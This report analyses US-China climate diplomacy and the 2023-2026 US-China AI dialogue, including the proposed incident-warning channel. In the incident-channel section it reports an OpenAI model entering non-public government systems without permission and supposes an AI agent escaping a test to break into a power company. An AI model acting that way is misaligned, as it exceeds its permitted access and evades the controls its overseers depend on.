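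Alternatively, China may have suspended the talks because it gave up very little by doing so. Belinda Schäpe, then a researcher at the think tank E3G, said the bilateral talks had made little progress since Glasgow. Bernice Lee of Chatham House noted that the declaration had contained no new targets. China could continue building wind and solar power without American help, and it would still negotiate at the UN. Three of the four likely subjects for the cancelled working group meeting were American requests.

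These explanations fit together, because a government that wants to protest will look for something the other side values more than it does. The August list supports this reading. It included military communication, drugs and the return of migrants, all subjects on which Washington wanted more from Beijing, and left out trade and finance. But China seems to have valued climate cooperation too, since its envoy kept writing to Kerry and resumed formal talks within days of Bali. COP27 gave China another reason to talk, since poorer countries could blame it as well as the United States for a failure there.

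The suspension gave China little identifiable leverage over Taiwan. Pelosi had already left Taiwan, and the president does not control where the Speaker of the House travels. Her successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of visiting Taipei, but China's military exercises are a more likely reason for that choice than the loss of climate talks.

If American enthusiasm was the main problem, one remedy would be a channel run by officials whose meetings attract little attention. But such officials lacked the authority to restart the talks in 2022, and the largest climate agreements had all needed the presidents. If the main problem was that China lost little by suspending talks, the channel should offer more that Beijing would miss. Woodroofe made this case for the working group, where specialists from both countries could get practical help with problems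 such as methane leaks or the switch to electric vehicles. Access to American technology and markets might have mattered more to China, but Washington was closing off both.

Shattuck wants the two governments to agree in advance not to suspend important talks in retaliation, and warns that AI talks are at "immense risk" without such an understanding. The agreement would help if Beijing intended to keep it. But Chinese officials have openly defended linking talks to other disputes since 2021, and a promise not to suspend them over Taiwan would be hardest to keep during a Taiwan crisis, when it would be needed.

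A government may also close or ignore a channel that would be useful in an emergency. China was firing missiles over Taiwan when it cancelled the military talks, which were meant to prevent accidents. During the balloon incident of February 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to former American diplomat Jay Kimmel.

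Climate commitments outside the bilateral relationship were safer from the dispute. The August measures did not affect China's duties under the Paris Agreement or the Kigali Amendment. China owed those duties to nearly every other country as well, so suspending them to punish the United States would have meant breaking promises to governments that had nothing to do with Pelosi's visit. Kerry and Xie also both attended COP27 while their own talks were frozen, so they could consult each other before either president had agreed to anything.

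## The US withdrawals and the record of the pledges

China stayed in the Paris Agreement throughout the dispute over Taiwan. The United States has left it twice, in 2020 and in January 2026, and is due to leave the 1992 climate convention in February 2027. The United States also missed its 2025 emissions target by a wide margin, while China reached one of its 2030 targets five years early and may have reached another.

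### Two exits from Paris and one from the convention

A country cannot give notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement until it has been a member for three years, and the exit takes effect a year after the notice. Trump announced the first US withdrawal in June 2017, but these rules prevented him from notifying the UN until November 2019 and kept the United States in the agreement until the day after he lost the 2020 election. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office. According to 21st Century Chronicle, the United States rejoined on 19 February 2021, after less than four months outside.

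The three-year wait had ended by Trump's second term, so only the one-year delay applied. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records that the UN received his notice a week after his inauguration.

| Step | First Paris exit | Second Paris exit | Climate convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 | 7 January 2026 |
| Notice to the UN | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
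| Effective date | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

The third exit goes further. In January 2026 Trump ordered the government to leave 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments (WRI, *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026)). The exit from the convention has not taken effect as of December 2026, so the United States is still formally a member (United Nations, *United States of America* (2026)), though in practice it has already left. It sent no delegation to COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November, the second summit in a row it had missed (Gelles and Friedman, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (2026)). Eighteen members of the House of Representatives attended and pressed for a return, but their visit did not change the country's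 status (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)).

Returning will be harder than it was in 2021. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* explains that a country that leaves the convention also leaves the agreements made under it, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining Paris. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that considers the exit unlawful, thinks a new two-thirds vote in the Senate would be nearly impossible to win. But it also argues that the next president could reverse the withdrawal without Congress, because the Senate's 1992 consent never expired.

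### Why one president could end it

Obama had joined the Paris Agreement on his own authority, so Trump could withdraw by sending a letter to the UN, without repealing a law or winning a vote. The Agreement doesn't require a country to give reasons for leaving or penalize it for leaving. The domestic policy behind the American target was almost as vulnerable. The Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan in February 2016, before it had taken effect, and Trump's first administration repealed it.

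Even if Obama had won the Senate's approval for the Paris Agreement, Trump might still have been able to leave it. The Senate approved the climate convention, and Trump is leaving that by letter as well. The US Constitution sets out how the country enters treaties but not how it leaves them. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without settling who has the power to end treaties.

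The 2020 law, by contrast, would keep the HFC cuts in force even if Trump withdrew from the Kigali Amendment by letter. Ordinary legislation seems to offer more protection than a Senate vote on a treaty for a pledge that has to outlast a president.

### The pledges against the results

The table sets the main promises of 2014 and 2015 against what had happened by late 2026.

| Pledge | Result |
|---|---|
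| US greenhouse gas emissions 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025 | Missed: about 18% below |
| Chinese carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 | Probably early: roughly flat since March 2024 |
| Non-fossil sources to supply around 20% of China's energy by 2030 | Met early: about 22% in 2025 |
| China's emissions per unit of economic output 60–65% below the 2005 level by 2030 | Lower end within reach, upper end in doubt |
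| Chinese national carbon market in 2017, covering six industries | Late: trading began in July 2021, in the power sector only |
| $3 billion from the US for the Green Climate Fund | Partly met: $2 billion paid |
| 20 billion yuan from China for other developing countries | Unclear: China reported 2 billion yuan of aid by 2022 |

The American figure comes from *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026), an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group. US emissions rose by 2.4% in 2025, faster than the economy. A cold winter helped raise emissions from buildings, and power plants also emitted more. The Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group, reports that Rhodium's analysis found Trump's second-term rollbacks had not been in place long enough to matter. Even without the 2025 increase, emissions would have been only about 20% below the 2005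 level, so the target was already out of reach when Trump returned to office. Semafor's *US emissions reductions fall short of Biden-era goals* (2026) reports that Rhodium later projected the cut would reach 27–41% by 2040. At the low end, the country would not meet Obama's 2025 target until the late 2030s.

China's emissions have stopped growing. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, estimates that they fell by 3.1% in the third quarter of 2026 and by 0.5% over the first nine months. Solar, wind and nuclear generation grew more than twice as much as electricity demand, and coal power fell. Electric vehicles made up 67% of passenger car sales in September. Emissions have risen once during the plateau, by 2% in early 2026, when more wind and solar power went to waste (Carbon Brief, *China’s CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*,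 2026).

It is too early to be sure that this was the peak. An oil crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and a shrinking construction industry account for part of the recent fall. Myllyvirta (2026) warned in *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months* that emissions were so close to their early 2024 level that a small jump could take them past it. Official plans allow for such a jump, since under them coal use plateaus only from 2027. The estimates also depend largely on Chinese official data, which have understated the country's coal use before. Myllyvirta partly gets around this by calculating power stations' coal use from the electricity they produce.

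China is behind its own schedule for reducing emissions per unit of output. It achieved a 12% reduction between 2020 and 2025, against a target of 18%. In December 2020 Xi raised the 2030 goal to more than 65% below the 2005 level, and Myllyvirta calculates that reaching it would now require a further 23% reduction in five years. His figures imply that China was about 55% below the 2005 level in 2025. To reach 60%, the lower end of the 2015 pledge, it would need a further 12% reduction, the same as it achieved in the previous five years.

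The carbon market has grown since its late start. In 2025 the government added steel, cement and aluminium to the power sector.

Both countries fell short of their climate finance pledges. The Obama and Biden administrations each paid $1 billion into the Green Climate Fund, and Trump has since halted American funding to help vulnerable countries. In 2022, Xie said China had provided 2 billion yuan in aid to other developing countries. If that aid counts towards the 20 billion yuan China promised in 2015, it had delivered a tenth of the total after seven years. Developed countries as a group did not reach their goal of $100 billion a year until 2022, two years late.

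### How much of this the agreements caused

American emissions fell by 18% even though the Clean Power Plan, the main policy behind the target, never took effect. By 2019 power-sector emissions were already about a third below the 2005 level, the cut the plan had required by 2030. Cheap gas had displaced much of the coal, and wind and solar had also become cheaper. The total fall was larger than the 11% that one critic had predicted in 2014 would occur without new climate policies, but state laws and Biden's clean energy subsidies probably explain some of the difference.

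China already had its 20% non-fossil goal before the Americans asked for it, and it has since built far more clean energy than its targets require. For 2026 the government aimed to add just over 200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, while the China Electricity Council projected more than 300. The targets are therefore probably not driving construction. Myllyvirta points instead to clean energy's contribution to investment and economic growth, which gives officials a reason to keep building regardless of the targets.

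China's emissions may have peaked early, but they did so at a high level. China now emits about 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, including emissions from cement, whereas in 2014 the International Energy Agency expected a peak of just over 10 billion tonnes from energy. This is consistent with the pledge, which did not specify a level for the peak.

Some evidence suggests that agreements can help indirectly. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley, 2019) reports survey experiments in which Americans supported emissions controls much more strongly in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement. The journalist Wallace-Wells, writing in Boston Review, observed that worldwide acceptance of the need to act had been firmest since 2015, though he did not consider Paris the primary reason for rising ambition. Both effects are plausible, but neither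 can be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. The US-China agreements had clearer effects on diplomacy. They changed the reporting rules and brought the Paris Agreement into force within a year.

### China without its partner

China did not use either American exit as a reason to leave or weaken its targets. In September 2020, six weeks before the first exit took effect, Xi promised that China's emissions would peak before 2030, instead of around 2030, and that the country would be carbon neutral by 2060.

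In September 2025, four months before the second US exit, China pledged to cut its emissions by 7–10% from their peak by 2035. Howe of Reuters notes that this was China's first commitment to reduce emissions. The target is low, and it is measured from a peak that the government has not yet declared. If emissions rose 5% before peaking, a 7% cut would leave them only about 2% below today's level. In December 2024, Biden had set a far more ambitious US target for 2035, a cut of 61–66% from the 2005 level, but Trump abandoned it within weeks.

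China has also taken a larger part in running the talks. In June 2026 it co-hosted a meeting of climate ministers in Brussels with the European Union and Canada. China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said there that the absence of some countries would not stop or slow the multilateral process, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest.

Still, the American absence has done harm that China has not made up for. A UN report in October 2026 named the United States as a major reason the world was losing ground on climate change, according to KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground*. Yaw Bediako Osafo, a Ghanaian who leads a group of African negotiators, told Gelles and Friedman that when the Americans had the microphone, "we all listened".

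### States, cities and California

Some American states kept working toward the Paris goals. The US Climate Alliance, a group of 24 governors, told the UN in a letter that it would stay committed to those goals (ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*). The governors' states hold more than half of the country's population. Many mayors had made similar promises in 2017.

California also has its own relationship with China, which Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger began building in the 2000s. The state signed a memorandum on climate cooperation with the NDRC in 2013. Governor Jerry Brown met Xi in Beijing days after Trump's announcement in June 2017. Governor Gavin Newsom met Xi in October 2023, and his trip produced a declaration on further cooperation. Wang and Bland call the California link a consistent success that shows how local governments can get around deadlock at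 the national level.

However, they give no estimate of the emissions it has saved. A state can also replace only part of what a national government does. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so these documents are not binding, and states have no seat at the UN talks. The federal government can also overrule state policy. In June 2025 Trump signed resolutions of Congress that cancelled California's permission to set stricter rules for vehicles, including its plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035. The main things to survive were contacts and exchanges, along with those state laws that the federal government could not easily undo.

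### What citizens want when the other side defaults

China's decision to carry on alone is surprising if one expects countries to cooperate through reciprocity, restraining themselves only while others do the same. Several surveys have tested whether the public thinks this way. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz 2013) distinguishes two forms of reciprocity. Intrinsic reciprocity means responding to foreign pollution by polluting more oneself. Extrinsic reciprocity is a form of linkage, because the country retaliates in another area, such as trade.

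They first analysed polls by other organisations. A 2009 survey asked about 1,000 adults in each of 13 countries whether their country should do as much as it could against climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average, 79% chose the first answer. In the United States, 76% did. A World Bank poll of 16 countries, taken before the Copenhagen summit, found that 86% wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement. The figure was 96% in China and 73% in the United States.

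Tingley and Tomz then ran their own experiment with 708 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant said what the United States should do in five situations, ranging from a large increase in other countries' fossil fuel use to a large decrease. The researchers scored the answers from −100 (a large American increase) to 100 (a large American cut). The average was 53 when other countries kept their use steady. It rose above 70 when they made large cuts but did not fall when they used more. The sample leaned heavily towards Democrats, but Republicans showed the same pattern.

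In a second part of the survey, participants read about a country that had promised to use less fossil fuel and then used much more. Half of them read that the promise was in a treaty.

| Response participants favoured | Promise only | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Increase US use of fossil fuels | 3% | 2% |
| Criticise the country publicly | 48% | 59% |
| Cut off trade with it | 37% | 51% |

Very few people in the survey wanted to punish a polluting country by polluting in return. Many more supported trade sanctions, especially if the country had broken a treaty. Nobody in the survey had to pay for those sanctions, so the results probably overstate how much voters would support them.

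Two later studies looked at China. Bernauer, Dong and colleagues (2016), in *Unilateral or Reciprocal Climate Policy?*, recruited 1,067 people through the Chinese social networks WeChat and Weibo. In their first experiment, participants read about a climate pledge by the United States, India or the European Union and were told that most experts thought it fair or unfair. Calling a pledge unfair made no statistically significant difference to support for Chinese climate policy. In the second experiment, between 50% and 65% of participants wanted China to cut emissions regardless of what other countries did, and this share changed little even when they read that China would lose jobs by acting alone. But about 60% of the participants were in their twenties, and about 90% were students or graduates. Many may have supported climate policy so strongly from the start that the experiment had little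 room to raise their support.

Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, surveyed larger samples of 3,000 people in China and 3,007 in the United States in November and December 2016, around the time of Trump's first election. Some participants read real figures on how coal use had changed in their own country and elsewhere. Everyone then picked one agreement from each of five pairs of invented climate agreements, which differed at random in cost, legal force, membership and other features. This method lets researchers work out how much each feature matters without asking about it directly.

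People in both countries preferred agreements that were cheap and legally strong and that included the big emitters. News of rising coal use abroad had little effect on these preferences. In one case, after participants read that British coal use had risen, the probability of choosing the most popular agreement fell by 12 percentage points but stayed above 75%. Americans who learned that China was burning more coal became more eager to include China in an agreement. Participants had to pick one of two agreements, so their choices show which one they preferred but not whether they would have accepted either. Reading about another country's coal use is also a milder test than seeing a partner withdraw from a treaty.

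Other studies suggest that foreign effort wins over some people, which is compatible with the finding that few withdraw their support when other countries fall short. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries and found that a foreign government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy only if the pledge was unconditional. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* tested support for a carbon tax among 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and found that joint action with other countries made the tax more popular.

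The Chinese results need more caution than the American ones. A majority of Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's Chinese participants failed to report that China's coal use had risen, although they had just seen the figures. The researchers suspected that the political climate was the reason, and found that excluding these participants did not change the results. The China Leadership Monitor suggests that some Chinese respondents may treat a survey as a test with right answers.

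Researchers have tried to measure this bias with list experiments. One group sees a list of harmless statements, and each person says only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus one sensitive statement. The difference between the two averages shows what share of people agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* found that support for the Communist Party was above 90% in direct questions but between 50% and 70% in list experiments. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* put the gap at 16 to 22 percentage points, but an earlier experiment described in *Making the List* found only 4. Climate is a less dangerous subject than the Party, but cutting emissions is official policy, so the 96% in the World Bank poll is probably too high.

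Even accurate polls would not predict what governments do. In nine American surveys between 2002 and 2013, about 80% of those with an opinion wanted their country to cut emissions whatever other countries did, but the United States later left the Paris Agreement twice. Tingley and Tomz suggested that interest groups might be blocking action, or that leaders might be holding back to win concessions abroad. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer expected reciprocity to matter more in trade and security than in climate, because many people have come to see cutting emissions as the right thing to do regardless of what others do.

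## The US-China talks on AI, 2023–2026

In November 2023, the day after the United States and China issued the Sunnylands Statement on climate, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their officials should also hold talks on AI. Three years later, the governments have a named dialogue and have promised to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but they have not said publicly how the warnings will work.

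### Geneva and Lima

The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars. They produced no joint statement or project. Their delegations were also oddly matched, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which included specialists in AI safety and sensitive technologies. The Chinese side was led by the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, which mainly manages relations with countries such as the United States. The Chinese agencies that usually negotiate on AI had supporting roles. Among them was the NDRC, the planning agency that had supplied China's chief climate negotiator.

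Geopolitechs infers that China saw the meeting mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had seen climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Diplomats who work on US relations every day are well placed to keep a dialogue going, but less able to discuss how to test a model or to promise that Chinese regulators will test one.

The Americans objected to the misuse of AI, including by China, probably referring to surveillance and disinformation, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, especially export controls on chips. China also wanted the United Nations to take the central role in writing AI rules, which the United States did not endorse. Both governments called the talks constructive and later agreed to a second round, but it did not take place before Biden left office.

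Biden's last meeting with Xi, in Lima in November 2024, produced a more definite result. The two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed on the point. The promise was easy to make because neither government had said it wanted a machine to make such a decision. It left open how far AI could shape the warnings and advice that reach a president, who might have only minutes to judge them. Biden had two months left in office, so he could do little to build on the agreement.

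### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Trump's second administration at first showed little interest in AI safety talks and dealt with China on AI mostly through arguments over chips and computing power. This had changed by May 2026, when Trump travelled to Beijing. His trip was the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

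In a television interview during the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed the change to how quickly the leading American models were becoming more powerful, including a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. He said the two governments would therefore set up a protocol of best practices to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. This is an easier subject for rivals than limits on their own models, because neither government wants a criminal group to have a powerful cyberweapon.

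Bessent presented the talks as compatible with competition, calling it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead in AI and crediting that lead for Beijing's interest in talking (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Trump was more doubtful about guardrails. He told Fox News that it was hard to say "Let's put on guardrails" to a competitor, though a moment later he said he wanted some.

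On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, which the White House had not yet formally announced. In 2014, by contrast, Obama and Xi announced their climate targets together, so neither government could later be vague about what it had promised. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a specialist forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

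The summit went ahead despite several new disputes. In the preceding weeks, the United States had sanctioned Chinese companies over Iran, and a memo from Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)). If the accusation is right, it complicates any exchange of technical knowledge, because the United States would be sharing testing methods with a government whose companies or agencies it suspects of stealing American models.

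### New York, 20 September

Officials began discussing the subject seriously four months later. On 20 September, three days before Xi's state visit began, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York.

*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He called it a move "from opaque to more transparency" and presented it as a means of communication, well short of a treaty. The Americans had also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

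Chinese officials said much less. Li called the talks "not bad". The official readout that China Daily published has one sentence on AI, with no mention of the American proposal.

Four days later, the Chinese Commerce Ministry said that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" in New York, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry meant the first under the trade consultation mechanism, since the two sides had discussed AI earlier in Geneva. Bessent and He were already using that mechanism to negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. AI had therefore moved from diplomats and security officials to those who manage the economic relationship. The economic officials meet regularly and have direct access to their presidents, but their usual work has little to do with testing AI models.

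### The Washington summit and its two texts

By the end of that week the American proposal had become an agreement. Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the White House published a fact sheet late on the 25th. China published its version on the 26th. Negotiators had spent nine months on the 2014 climate announcement. The two governments published the AI agreement within five days of the meeting in New York, which they managed by leaving out almost everything that would make the channel work.

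Each official text gives AI a few sentences. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
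| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese text does not use the term, and neither does *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a short bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua. The Chinese Foreign Ministry did use it in November, but it was reporting Trump's words.

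The difference may be harmless, since Trump's administration uses the two terms for the same technology, and climate negotiators often let each side keep its own language, as Biniaz did with differentiation. But many AI researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system that surpasses humans at nearly everything. If an official in a crisis took the American term in that sense, very little would qualify as an "SI incident", while an "AI incident" could be a fault in any military or commercial system. Vague wording helped governments sign a climate agreement, but an official deciding whether to send a warning needs more exact terms.

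Both governments presented the result as useful. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). But Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The presidents also agreed that their governments would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, who saw these working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders. The governments have not explained how the military line and the AI channel would work together. If an AI system misdirected a warship, for example, either might be the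 right one to use.

### How the incident channel would work

The available statements establish only the outline of the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the gaps on 17 November, two days before the presidents met again.

| Question | Public answer by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Who would send a warning? | Either government, about an incident involving its own models |
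| How quickly? | "Swiftly" in Bessent's account, with no time limit |
| Which incidents count? | "Serious" ones, with no agreed threshold |
| Who would staff the channel? | Unknown |
| What would a warning contain? | Unknown |
| What must the other side do next? | Unknown |

The threshold is the hardest of these to settle. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics without permission. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. This is the kind of behaviour the channel is for, but the harm seems to have been small and China was not involved, so it is hard to say whether Washington should tell Beijing about a case like this. Including such cases could lead to many reports, but if they are excluded, each government will judge its own companies'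 accidents and will have reasons to call them minor.

A government also has to learn of an incident before it can report one. Private companies run most of the relevant models, so the channel depends on what they tell their own governments and how soon.

Christopher LaRoche worries that one government could mistake an AI accident for an attack by the other, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test in California and broke into a Chinese power company. The company's engineers would see an intrusion from the United States and might well take it for an attack. A prompt American warning could prevent that, but only if Chinese officials believed it. They might not, because a government that had attacked deliberately would also have a motive to call it an accident. LaRoche wants the two governments to agree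 beforehand on when to give notice and how to respond. A warning call might also go unanswered, as Austin's call to the Chinese military did during the balloon incident.

On 2 October, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, which discussed what the November round should cover. It quoted people connected to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been very short in September, so the two sides had left the details for November. The article said the two sides should first classify AI risks by type and severity, since they could hardly cooperate on "major risks" without agreeing on what these were. It said they should then decide which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and what would happen if a government failed to report.

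That last item is surprising from a Chinese outlet, because China has resisted outside checks on its climate policy since Copenhagen. The state media account called for consequences if a government broke the reporting rules, whereas Bessent had described the channel as nothing like a treaty. The demand may mean little, since the account does not speak for the negotiators and strict rules are easy to demand before anyone has drafted them. It also makes sense for the country that is behind in the technology, because if the most powerful models are American, most of the early warnings would presumably go from Washington to Beijing.

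### The Shenzhen meeting and human control

Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected officials to exchange testing methods, as well as practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, The Straits Times reported. The Chinese summary of the September agreement did not mention testing, so Beijing may not have accepted this agenda.

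Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. At the wider APEC gathering, Trump rejected global AI rules but conceded that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate to keep AI under human control.

Trump's and Xi's positions conflict less than the headlines suggested. Trump objected to global rules, which a non-binding dialogue between two governments would not create. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, described in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence". They disagree mainly about what the talks might lead to. Xi had called in July for shared international rules and technical standards, and Trump has ruled out anything of the kind.

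The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached a more specific agreement. AsiaOne quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He counted this among the trip's main achievements.

The published Chinese accounts are more general. EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Foreign Ministry's version, only Xi's call for human control of AI. A Caixin headline from the day of the meeting likewise reports Xi as saying that the two countries *should* keep AI under human control, which is an appeal and not yet an agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions an agreed plan of action, but the plan concerns the relationship as a whole. China does not appear to have confirmed in public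 that Xi agreed to anything about military decisions, though Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately. If the two governments later disagree about what Xi said, they will have no shared text to consult.

The Lima statement dealt only with nuclear weapons, while Bessent's version covers major military actions, which could include a missile strike on a ship or a large cyberattack. But his version may also be weaker. In Lima the presidents spoke of human *control* over a decision, whereas Bessent spoke of humans being *involved* in decisions that an AI system makes. An officer who approves every target on a machine's list, without time to check any of them, is involved in the decisions but may not be in control of them. Bessent also did not say where an action becomes "major", or how either country could verify that the other was complying, which would be difficult because a satellite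 photograph of a missile launcher doesn't show how someone decided to fire it.

### What each government wants from the talks

American officials have openly said they want to stay ahead of China. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June Bessent ranked a Chinese lead above every other AI risk. Someone who believes this will accept measures that make AI safer without slowing American companies, such as a warning line or an exchange of testing methods, and will refuse most others. Bessent has also stressed that American companies have cooperated with the government voluntarily. This limits what Washington could offer, because it cannot easily promise Beijing that American laboratories will run certain tests if it does not require them to.

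Former American officials argued in July that the talks would also give the United States insight into China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument probably helps to defend the talks against American critics, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to say very little. China's brief readouts suggest that its officials are aware of the argument.

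China's aims are harder to establish because its officials have said much less. Guo described the two countries as major AI powers with a joint responsibility. A dialogue also puts Xi on an equal footing with Trump, much as the 2014 announcement did with Obama. China would also like other countries to have a say. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the talks to include more countries' views, in line with Beijing's preference for the United Nations. This position suits China, which expects many developing countries to support it at the UN, but it may also be sincere, since an escaped model could do damage anywhere.

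Bessent thinks China is talking because it is behind. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation. China also joined the Geneva talks in 2024, and both then and now it has had an obvious interest in calmer relations with its largest rival. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could get in the way.

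### Chip controls

China most wants American concessions on the advanced chips used to train frontier models. In Geneva, Chinese officials protested against export controls. In New York, Greer said the talks did not include the controls on chips or on the equipment used to make them. China still agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls without waiting for the next round. Xi still met Trump at the airport. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that he had never done this for a foreign leader. On 24 November, Caixin reported that the United States had added Megaspeed and other South-East Asian companies to its export blacklist, including one with links to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

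So far, China has not linked AI talks to other disputes as it did climate talks in 2022. It has complained about the chip controls but kept talking. One possible reason is that it gets something else from the relationship, including a trade truce that the presidents have extended to 10 January 2027. Another is that the chips on offer are of little value to it. The best chip that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, may sell to China under licence is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. If so, easier licences for the H200 would gain the Americans very little, and Washington is least willing to sell the chips that China does want.

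The American position resembles Kerry's in 2021, when he wanted climate to be a "standalone" issue. Bessent says the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition". That argument is more reasonable for military accidents than for most of AI policy, because a country loses little by having an officer confirm a strike. It is weaker for the exchange of testing methods, because American officials want China to test its models more carefully but also to have less computing power, some of which it would need for testing.

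Placing AI in the trade channel ties the AI talks to trade disputes. If the truce collapsed in January, the officials responsible for AI would also be fighting over tariffs and rare earths, and might have little time for AI. But the arrangement could also protect the AI dialogue. China left trade alone when it retaliated over Pelosi's visit, presumably because it had more to lose there.

### The missing November round

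It is unclear whether the round promised for November took place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible Chinese department, without naming it (Wallstreetcn (2026)). By 17 November the governments had announced no date. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit had ended, Caixin still described the dialogue as set for November.

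Neither government appears to have reported a meeting since, or named anyone who took part in one. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the conversation in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said beforehand would advance the dialogue. Both texts promise only an "exchange" and don't say between whom. Either event would therefore satisfy the September wording, but it wouldn't show that technical specialists had started work on the threshold, the staffing or the contents of a warning.

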